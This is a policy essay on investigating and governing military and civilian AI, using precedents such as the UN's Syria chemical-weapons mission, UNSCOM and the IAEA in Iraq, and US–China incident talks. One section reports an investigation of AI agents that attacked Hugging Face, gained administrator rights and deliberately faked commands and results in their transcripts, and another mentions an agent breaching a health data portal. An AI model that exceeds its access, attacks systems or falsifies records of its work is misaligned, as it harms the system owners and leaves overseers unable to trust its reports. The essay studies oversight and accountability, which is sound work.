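In *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024) consider the independence of the UN secretary-general's investigative mechanism from the Security Council a major strength, because no permanent member can veto an investigation. But the secretary-general cannot force a government to let investigators in.

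The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) normally investigates chemical attacks in countries that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria had not joined when allegations of chemical attacks there began, so OPCW inspectors could enter only as part of the UN secretary-general's team.

### Five months to reach Damascus

On 20 March 2013 the Syrian government asked UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to investigate an attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. He set up a mission the next day. France and Britain asked him to include other places, and UN officials told Syria that he had to consider every credible allegation. An advance team waited in Cyprus for five weeks. The UN and Syria settled the terms only in mid-August, and the inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August.

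Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of the same city. Ban told the team to investigate that attack first. The government and the rebels agreed to stop fighting for five hours a day from 26 to 29 August. A sniper fired on the team's convoy on the first day, and the inspectors spent only about seven and a half hours at the sites, according to the United Nations (2013).

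The Swedish scientist Åke Sellström led the mission. The United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) lists 13 members from the OPCW and five from the World Health Organization (WHO). Ban had asked the OPCW for a fact-finding team and WHO for technical support on public health and clinical questions. Broadly, the OPCW supplied the procedures for collecting, sealing and analysing samples, and WHO supplied the medical methods. Both reported to Ban through Sellström.

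### What the samples showed

Doctors in Ghouta used the team's checklist to select 80 survivors. The inspectors examined 36 of them and obtained blood from 34. One laboratory found signs of sarin in 29 of the blood samples and another in 31. Only one laboratory had finished its urine tests, and 14 of its 15 samples were positive. The team also took 30 environmental samples, and most contained sarin or chemicals related to it.

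An inspector kept each sample in sight or under a tamper-proof seal until OPCW laboratory staff received it at Rotterdam airport, with Syrian representatives watching. The OPCW then divided the samples among laboratories it had already approved. The mission would not rely on a government's samples unless it could verify who had handled them. It therefore set aside Russian results from Khan al-Asal and French results from Saraqueb, although both were positive for sarin.

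Governments had reported 16 attacks in all. The mission found enough credible information to investigate seven, and it graded its conclusions.

| Place, 2013 | Finding | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August | "Clear and convincing evidence" of use on a relatively large scale | Short visits, and people had already moved some fragments |
| Khan al-Asal, 19 March | Credible information supporting the allegation | No site visit and no usable samples |
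| Jobar, 24 August | Probable small-scale use | Mine clearance had disturbed the site |
| Saraqueb, 29 April | Evidence suggesting small-scale use | No site visit, so no link between the place and a victim with sarin in her organs |
| Ashrafiah Sahnaya, 25 August | Evidence suggesting small-scale use | The mission's own blood samples were negative |
| Bahhariyeh, 22 August | Not corroborated | No positive blood samples |
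| Sheik Maqsood, 13 April | No conclusion | No witnesses the mission could reach |

At Ashrafiah Sahnaya, the Syrian government supplied five blood samples that it said hospital staff had taken on the day of the attack. DNA tests matched the samples to the patients, and all five were positive for sarin. The mission's own samples, taken days and weeks later, were negative. The DNA tests could not show where the patients had been exposed to sarin.

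### From "whether" to "who"

Ban's mandate did not authorize the team to investigate who was responsible, as IPS's *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013) reported. But the inspectors published the rockets' measurements and estimated that the ones that landed in eastern Ghouta had come from the northwest. Outside analysts used these details to look for launch sites and disagreed about the rockets' range.

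Although the team kept to this limit, a Russian deputy foreign minister called its Ghouta report one-sided within days. But Syria let the team return in late September and finish its work, which it might not have done if the team had had the power to accuse it.

In August 2015 the Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria (OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, *Fact Sheet OPCW*, 2018). UNODA called this task unique among the two organisations' past investigations of chemical weapons. By then Syria had joined the convention, and the OPCW had its own fact-finding mission there. That mission established whether an attack had probably involved chemicals, and the Joint Investigative Mechanism investigated who had carried it out.

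The Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three attempts to extend the mechanism's mandate in October and November 2017, so it closed. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let its secretariat identify perpetrators in Syria. In its first report, in April 2020, the secretariat's new Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017.

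Russia could then no longer veto attribution, but the OPCW lost some of its reputation for neutrality among the states that had voted against the change. The OPCW could take on this role because its members had already banned chemical weapons and given it the job of enforcing the ban. WHO had no comparable mandate and stayed out of attribution.

### Iraq: two teams, one set of sites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687 gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM. The IAEA was an established organisation with civilian duties in many countries, while UNSCOM dealt only with Iraq and borrowed most of its experts from governments.

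UNSCOM could designate undeclared sites for both teams to inspect. It also supplied the IAEA with helicopters, photographs from an American U-2 spy plane and information from foreign intelligence services. The IAEA needed this help because before the war its inspectors had visited the nuclear sites Iraq declared but missed a large secret weapons programme. Some American officials wanted UNSCOM to take over the nuclear work as well.

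In September 1991 a joint team found documents in Baghdad on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi forces surrounded the inspectors in a car park for four days. Some of the findings reportedly reached Washington before they reached the IAEA in Vienna, which annoyed the agency's leadership and gave Iraq a reason to call the team's leader a spy.

The two bodies also progressed at different rates. By 1998 the IAEA had few open questions about Iraq's past nuclear programme, while UNSCOM still had serious questions about biological and chemical weapons. Russia wanted the Security Council to close the nuclear file, and the United States resisted. Because the files were separate, the IAEA could report progress without waiting for UNSCOM, but governments could use that progress to argue for easing pressure on Iraq.

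In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports did lasting damage to UNSCOM, and that December the Security Council replaced it with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. The IAEA kept its role and returned to Iraq in 2002. It still accepted intelligence from governments but checked it. In March 2003 its director general told the Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

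A civilian AI agency that helped a military inquiry would also be tempted to accept useful secrets from intelligence services. These services may know which model an army is running, and they may expect something in return for sharing it.

### What a health agency has to lose

WHO works in countries with their governments' permission. In October 2013, a few weeks after Sellström's team left Damascus, WHO confirmed a polio outbreak in eastern Syria and needed the government's cooperation to vaccinate children. If the government had suspected WHO's doctors of collecting evidence against it, it could have refused visas or withheld disease reports.

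Staff may also be in danger. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden. Taliban commanders in Waziristan banned polio vaccination the following year, and gunmen killed several vaccinators. Polio workers were suspected of spying even though WHO had not run the fake campaign.

Agreements can limit these risks. WHO and the UN signed a memorandum on support for the secretary-general's investigations in January 2011, before the war in Syria, so they did not have to devise an arrangement during the crisis. Ban's request then confined WHO to the health aspects. These limits protected WHO only partly, because the head of its component also signed the letter presenting the mission's conclusions. An agency that wanted more distance could supply a technical annex and let the head of the inquiry draw the conclusions.

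Biological weapons would make the separation harder. It may be unclear at first whether an outbreak is natural, so WHO could already be treating patients when the secretary-general's team arrives. Jakob and colleagues want more detailed preparation for parallel health and weapons investigations. The arrangement is untested in a real case because no secretary-general has used the mechanism for a suspected biological attack.

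A frontier AI agency's inspectors would probably face less physical danger than weapons investigators, but the agency would also depend on access. Companies would show it unreleased models and security weaknesses. If that information could end up in a war crimes inquiry, their lawyers might advise them to reveal as little as possible. The agency could reduce this risk by training outside experts for a roster, as UNODA does, instead of sending its own inspectors on weapons investigations.

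### What investigators could see at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests what access an AI inquiry needs. OpenAI invited the investigators for two days and let them return twice when they found gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and spoke to nine of the company's researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, although OpenAI supplied free computing worth about $400,000 for the analysis.

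This was generous access by the industry's standards, as the investigators acknowledged. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of records. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so they could not run it to repeat the agents' behaviour or check whether a small change would have prevented it.

OpenAI also had to agree to the questions. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how far the intruders had got and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR stated that the company had made no unexplained cuts that mattered to the conclusions. The investigators acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their findings.

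One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that an air accident board has. That standard is reasonable for serious incidents, but it needs legislation because companies are unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

The records were another difficulty. Over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had deliberately faked, mostly in small and obvious tests. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy much, but could not rule it out. To check for missing records, they took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents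 in their data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A permanent agency could at least keep analysis tools from several developers and compare their results.

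### What a frontier agency could lend

Suppose a military forum opens an inquiry into the drone that destroyed an ambulance, and its head asks the civilian agency whether the model was likely to mistake an ambulance for a military vehicle. The agency's evaluators could test the company's original model and the army's version on thousands of suitable pictures of ambulances. If both often made the mistake, the fault probably came from the original. If only the army's version did, the fine-tuning or the cut-down installation would be more likely causes.

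Laboratories testing a model would need to run each test many times, because some models can give different answers to the same input. They would also need reference tests with known results, much as the OPCW sends its laboratories control samples alongside the real ones. An inquiry could give two laboratories in different countries identical copies of the logs, with a few planted errors, and check whether both found the errors.

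The agency could also lend investigators a secure laboratory where they could examine the company's weights without taking a copy away. This would protect trade secrets and keep other armies from obtaining the model. Log specialists could reconstruct what the drone's camera recorded, what the model inferred and whether an operator had time to intervene.

The borrowed evaluators would answer the technical question and state their confidence, ideally in grades like those in the Syrian report. Their findings would not settle whether the attack was lawful. A commander might have ignored a warning about the model's error rate, or the ministry might have hidden the test results from him. The evaluators would leave those decisions for the military inquiry to examine, just as Sellström's team left the question of who fired the rockets to others.

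Evaluators on loan to a weapons inquiry could face conflicting duties if they found a fault that also affected civilian products. The inquiry might want secrecy until it reported, while the agency would want to warn other users at once. The loan agreement should let the evaluators pass on a description of the fault, without the military details, as soon as they are reasonably sure of it. WHO would expect similar freedom if its doctors found a contagious disease during a weapons inquiry.

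### A trigger, custody and classified access

Lending experts is useful only if there is an inquiry for them to join, and no military AI forum has one. The UN secretary-general's mechanism is triggered by an alleged breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol or related customary law, which ban the use of chemical and biological weapons. No comparable ban covers AI models, so governments would have to choose another trigger, such as credible evidence that an AI system had killed civilians unlawfully or had broken into another country's essential services without orders.

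The General Assembly could create such a trigger by majority vote. The trigger would need a threshold, because victims may blame AI for attacks that did not involve it. The Syrian mission used a questionnaire to request maps, weather data and medical records. Investigators of alleged AI attacks might use a similar one to request network logs, recovered hardware and the reasons for suspecting that software had made the decision.

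Custody of evidence would be harder to arrange than it was for blood and soil samples. A laboratory can detect traces of sarin in a sealed sample even after the sarin breaks down, but someone can edit a log without leaving a trace. An army could reduce the doubt by giving a neutral office a cryptographic hash of every model version it deploys. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Investigators could later confirm that the army had handed over a registered version, and the office would learn nothing about the model from the hash alone.

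A hash has a limit similar to the DNA tests' at Ashrafiah Sahnaya. It would identify the file but would not establish that the drone had been running it. To establish that, the drone would need to have recorded the hash of its own software in a log that its operators could not alter, and the army would need to have installed that log before the attack.

The hardest part is access to classified systems. Syria requested an investigation itself, yet took nearly five months to admit the inspectors, and an army has more reason to protect a targeting system. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access", under which a government may cover equipment or log off computers during an inspection as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns. For AI, the agency could write the tests and let cleared military staff run them on the classified network with an inspector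 present. Only the scores would leave the building.

Civilian investigators can get military data when domestic law supports them. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board led the investigation and the Army took part. The board had the altimeters of three similar helicopters tested and found discrepancies of roughly 80 to 130 feet. It did not have to decide whether the Army's mission was justified. But the board and the Army belong to the same government, an advantage that no international agency has.

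Without the army's cooperation, an AI inquiry would have less evidence than Sellström had. His best evidence came from the victims and the ground around them, so the Syrian government did not control all of it. The operator of a military model holds most of the important records. Some physical evidence may remain. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a commercial Nvidia computing module in a Russian attack drone that searches for targets by itself, and an inquiry could examine such a module if its storage survived. Otherwise, it could still interview witnesses, test the public version of the model, and publish a cautious finding like the one on Khan al-Asal.

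## Ways to allocate cases and close gaps between forums

A military inquiry can borrow civilian experts only after a forum has taken the case. Governments therefore need a rule for allocating cases and a way to move a case when the rule assigns it to the wrong forum or to none. Four allocation rules have serious supporters.

### Four rules and their supporters

Under a rule based on the user or the purpose, a civilian agency handles civilian AI and military forums handle the rest. The General Assembly chose this rule for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and the proposed International AI Organization would mostly follow it. The rule appeals mainly because governments can support work on one side without conceding anything on the other. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has also pursued the two sides separately, and his successor will take over both efforts. Hickok, Rotenberg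 and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, report that he announced a child-safety pledge and a global fund for AI at the Dialogue in July. On the military side, he has repeatedly called for binding rules against machines that kill without human involvement.

A rule based on stages puts development under an agency, whoever the eventual user is, and leaves military use to military forums. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that would suit the development role. National regulators would require notice before a large training run, later a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps their approval. The agency would harmonise and monitor these national rules. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in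 time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor can run this check without learning what the chip is computing.

That check is the best argument for dividing by stage, because it works the same way for a company and an army. A defence ministry might also accept it more readily than an inspection. Belfield adds that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, and that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But he assumes that progress will keep requiring more computing power. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the scheme. An army can also fine-tune a finished model with far less computing power than training it took.

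A single body for civilian and military AI would not have to sort cases. The best-known precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946. Under it, nations would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control for emerging technologies.

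The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews. They contrast it with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. The comparison is discouraging for AI, because China would have little reason to accept a body that preserved an American lead. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there, CNews reported.

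One body need not do every job. Ho and colleagues divide the work among four institutions, which would handle scientific consensus, standards, access to AI, and safety research. Governments could let some of these cover military AI and not others. A scientific commission would be the easiest to extend. Ho and colleagues list keeping an appropriate scope among the main challenges for the standards body.

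The United States wants no international body with authority over AI. Trump has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI.) The best argument for this position is that national regulators can act quickly and have legal power. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in about 90 minutes, which no treaty body could have done. A national regulator can also enter a company's offices under a court order. But it has little power over a foreign developer, and its own government may be the customer.

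The US position leaves room for deals between governments. After the November summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

### China's and Russia's positions

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported discussions at the UN on setting up "an international institution to govern AI". It also urged countries, especially large ones, to be prudent and responsible in military uses of AI, but did not specify whether the institution would cover those uses. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

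In practice China has kept the civilian and military tracks apart. It sent its main paper on military AI to the CCW in December 2021, and it supports the UN's civilian bodies, whose mandates exclude military AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador Fu Cong said that opposition to global rules served an attempt by "some major powers" to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. His argument was about access to technology, and it does not commit China to letting inspectors see its army's models.

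Russia is closest to the rule based on purpose, since its 2026 draft resolution excludes military uses and its delegates want to keep the autonomous weapons talks in the CCW. Neither position includes an agency with inspectors. Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that an AI equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely. He considers verification practically impossible because developers may keep advanced work secret, the technology has many users, and it spreads quickly into other systems. This is his opinion, not state policy, though it would suit a government that does not want verification.

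China, Russia and the United States disagree about civilian AI. China wants a UN institution, Russia wants UN support for development without monopolies, and the United States wants neither. They behave rather similarly on military AI, and none of them has offered an international body access to its armed forces' models.

### The four rules on the same four cases

The next table is meant to test the rules themselves, so it assumes that governments have created the civilian agency and given the military forums the power to ask for records. Neither is true today, and without these assumptions nearly every cell would contain a gap, whatever the rule.

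| Case | By user or purpose | By stage | One body for both | No international body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial model in military decision support | Overlap: both forums have users of the model, and their demands on the developer may conflict | Clear at first; overlap once the developer sends the army updates | Clear | Gap: only national governments can act |
| A model that a defence ministry trains for itself | Clear: the military forum | Overlap, and conflict if the agency wants records that military rules keep secret | Clear on paper; gap if the state refuses to join | Gap |
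| An AI agent that enters a foreign network, operator unknown | Gap until someone identifies the operator | Gap for the intrusion, though the agency could examine the model once someone identifies it | Clear | Gap, unless the two governments have their own channel |
| Open weights in an autonomous drone | Overlap: the military forum has the drone, and both forums have users of the weights | Gap for the army's retraining, which falls between release and use | Clear, but overlap if the CCW talks continue | The CCW talks for the drone; gap for the model |

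The single body performs best but is the least likely to be created. If states refused to join, cases it would have clearly resolved would be left uncovered, starting with the ministry's own model.

The other results depend a good deal on who trained the model. The user rule handles the ministry's model easily because the builder and the user are the same, whereas the stage rule puts an outside agency inside a secret programme. For a commercial model, the stage rule is easier to apply than the user rule, since the agency can examine the company's work without entering a military building. Drafters could combine the two by applying the stage rule to models that companies train and the user rule to models that ministries train. Ministries could then avoid the agency by moving projects in-house, so the treaty would need to keep at least the chip checks for everyone.

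Neither rule works when the operator is unknown, and combining them doesn't help. Nobody can sort a case by user without knowing who the user is, and the stage rule covers the model but not the break-in, so something other than an allocation rule has to start the response.

### What the theory of regime complexes adds

The present arrangement is what political scientists call a regime complex. Kal Raustiala and David Victor defined the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) as a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a hierarchy among them.

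Their case was the ownership of seeds and other plant material. In 1983, members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation treated this material as the common heritage of mankind. The 1992 biodiversity convention recognised each state's sovereign rights over it. A 1994 trade agreement required governments to protect plant varieties through patents or some other effective system. Different ministries negotiated the three texts, and no text outranked the others.

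Raustiala and Victor drew several conjectures from this. Negotiators in a regime complex always have to work around rules that exist elsewhere. They take a proposal to whichever forum suits them. Where two sets of rules overlap, they often agree on vague wording and work out what it means later, in practice. A government may even create an inconsistency on purpose to force a change in a forum where it has been losing.

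Some of this fits military AI rather well. The General Assembly left "military domain" undefined in both of its resolutions, even though the term marks the boundary between them. But the seed case was mostly about who owned a valuable resource, and no army had to open a secret programme. It is also a single case, so it can help identify what to look for in AI governance but can't be used to predict how often a model will fall between two forums.

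Forum shopping, which means choosing the friendliest venue, can lead to conflicting rulings. Chile closed its ports to Spanish boats that fished for swordfish in the southeast Pacific, saying it was protecting the stock. In 2000 the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization, where the case would be about trade. The dispute also went to the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg, where Chile could argue about conservation. The two bodies might have given incompatible rulings in the same dispute, but the parties suspended both cases in 2001 and eventually settled.

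A developer could end up in the same position as those boats if a civilian agency ordered it to patch every copy of its model while a military forum backed an army that refused outside changes. Settling the swordfish dispute took patience and a mutual wish to trade, both of which might be missing in a dispute between rival armies.

Forum shopping can also help, as it did with the treaty banning landmines. Forum shopping is most harmful when a government uses it to avoid a decision that a forum is ready to make.

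In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared the history of environmental, trade and security institutions to assess whether AI needs one central organisation. They argued that a central body would have more political power and would save governments the cost of attending many meetings, but that it might be slow and brittle and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. Its effect on forum shopping and coordination would depend on its design. They concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad structure might be worse than fragmentation.

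They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and advised watching whether the separate institutions organised themselves or proved inadequate. The ozone and climate treaties show that separate institutions can organise themselves. Under the ozone treaty, industry replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with others that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty's members agreed to phase those down too, but only in 2016, nearly three decades after signing the original treaty.

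This analysis is also limited because it relies on historical parallels rather than measurements, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp published it before companies were selling frontier models to armies. They mainly asked how many institutions there should be, but with dual-use models the boundary between institutions matters more, because two well-linked forums could do better than one that excludes armies. By their proposed test, the civilian and military tracks have not organised themselves much so far.

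### A default and a duty to refer

A residual clause assigns one forum every case that is not on another forum's list, much as the US Commerce Department handles exports that are not on the munitions list. The assignment is automatic, so the forums do not have to meet to decide who takes a case. For AI, the civilian agency is the natural choice because the military forums have no permanent staff.

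The clause fails if the military list is too broad. An entry for "models adapted for defence" could remove most of the leading developers' work from the agency's jurisdiction. The clause also fails if the listed forum does nothing, which is a real danger when that forum works by consensus. Drafters could require that a case return to the agency if the military forum has not opened it within 90 days. This deadline would not help with a country that has joined the CCW but not the agency, because that country would have no obligations to the agency.

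Under mandatory referral, a forum that finds evidence of a matter outside its mandate must send that evidence to the forum responsible. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has such a duty. Its inspectors check civilian nuclear material, and its board must report a state's non-compliance to the Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's duty to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council has not been automatic in practice. By late 2003 the IAEA had established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years, but its board did not formally find non-compliance until September 2005 or report the case to the Council until February 2006. In 2011 the board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor, and the Council took no action. A referral can therefore fail because the sender delays or because the receiver ignores it. An AI treaty could let the civilian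 AI agency's technical staff refer cases without a vote and require the receiving forum to reply in writing. These rules would not force the forum to act, but they would make its inaction visible.

### Joint committees and shared definitions

A joint committee can meet on fixed dates or whenever either chair asks. The usual weakness, as in the UN's joint meetings on space, is that delegates discuss issues together but decide in separate committees. A joint committee would be more useful if it could settle a few practical matters itself, such as which forum should question a developer first.

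A duty to consult can also let one body obstruct the other. In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed that each would consult the other before starting work in which the other had a substantial interest, with the aim of reaching mutual agreement. Critics have long claimed that this allowed the IAEA to hold back research on radiation and health, but the WHO denies this. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid the same suspicion by requiring each body to consult the other but not to obtain its consent.

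Different organisations can share definitions, which matter whenever someone drafts a text or classifies a case. The Council of Europe and the European Union both based their legal definitions of an AI system on the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their scope clauses on defence still differ, so a shared definition of AI does not settle whose AI the rules cover.

Governments may also prefer to keep their own terms. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" for the technology, while the Chinese statement on the same meeting referred to AI. For incident reporting, the more important terms are "operator", "deployment" and "serious harm". Two forums that define these differently could receive the same report and disagree about whether it described a reportable incident.

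### Incident reports, whoever the user is

A reporting duty can depend on an incident's effects, so the reporter doesn't need to know who caused it. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, is a good precedent. It covers radioactive releases that could matter for another country's safety, and it applies to any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on submarines. Reporting of nuclear weapons accidents stayed voluntary, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do it.

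Such a duty is weakest at military sites. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test range killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Several Russian stations in an international monitoring network then stopped transmitting data.

For AI, the trigger might be an agent's unauthorised access to systems in another country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought this was a likely trigger for a US–China arrangement. He pointed out that each government would first need a law requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for telling the other government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

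That threshold may be too high. Other governments would have wanted to hear about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, even though those agents did not shut down a hospital. But if the threshold were low, officials would soon stop reading reports about minor faults.

Victims, as well as developers and armies, should be able to report incidents, so that warnings can go out before anyone knows whether the operator was a company, a criminal or a ministry. This is the only one of the six tools that deals directly with unknown operators. It would still miss an incident that stayed inside a classified network, because the army might be the only victim.

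### A referee for disputed cases

A referee would act when two forums claim the same case, or when both decline it. The International Court of Justice has already ruled on a question of this kind. In 1993 the World Health Organization's assembly asked the Court whether using nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health. In July 1996 the Court refused to answer, by 11 votes to 3. The judges reasoned that the organisation could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that this work did not depend on whether a state used them lawfully, and that regulating arms belonged elsewhere in the UN system. On the same day they answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

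Given the ruling, a civilian AI agency probably could not ask the Court whether an army's use of a model was lawful. But it could argue, by analogy, that a mandate for AI safety includes the effects of military systems on civilian networks. An express military exclusion in the agency's scope clause, like the one in resolution 79/325, would make that argument much harder.

Three years is too long to settle a dispute about software. A small standing panel, with one member from each forum and a neutral chair, could decide faster, and the agency could keep the evidence safe in the meantime. But unlike the US State Department, the panel would have no president to back its decisions, and it would fail as soon as a major power ignored it. Governments that reject outside courts in other treaties would presumably reject this panel too. It might work best for modest questions, such as which forum holds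 a file, where a government has little to lose.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, the two governments that oppose each other most on global AI rules, have started a formal dialogue on AI governance. The Chinese foreign ministry announced it after Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The first round took place in September, within the two countries' trade consultations. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it, as Wallstreetcn reported from a Chinese commerce ministry briefing.

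After the Washington summit later that month, both governments said they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House said the dialogue would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

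The quoted passages neither mention nor exclude military AI, and they do not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), cites people close to China's negotiators on the agenda for November. They wanted to agree on which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a side failed to report. They also wanted a common understanding of when a model's behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.

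In a November speech, Bessent said the aims included prompt warnings about serious incidents, fewer misunderstandings, and an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also wanted to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command", which could refer to companies' AI agents or the military's.

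Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first rule would affect target lists and small drones, which the second might not. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

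VOA reported that the understanding rests on Bessent's account, since no written statement from the talks contains it. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites similar wording from China's state news agency. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. United Daily News had reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did.

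The presidents have discussed both civilian and military AI, but their officials have not clearly linked the two. The channel does not exclude military AI, so either side could use it to report a runaway military agent. But finance and trade officials run the dialogue, and they may not know what is happening on a classified network. The two governments did focus on military AI in an earlier attempt, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent mainly technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

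The channel could help most when the operator is unknown and one side might mistake a malfunction for an attack. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina also raised this danger. But the other side might not answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Staff who practise together on invented incidents would be more likely to answer, and the scholar recommended such joint exercises.

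Even a reliable line would connect only two countries. Australia, which found in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, is not one of them.
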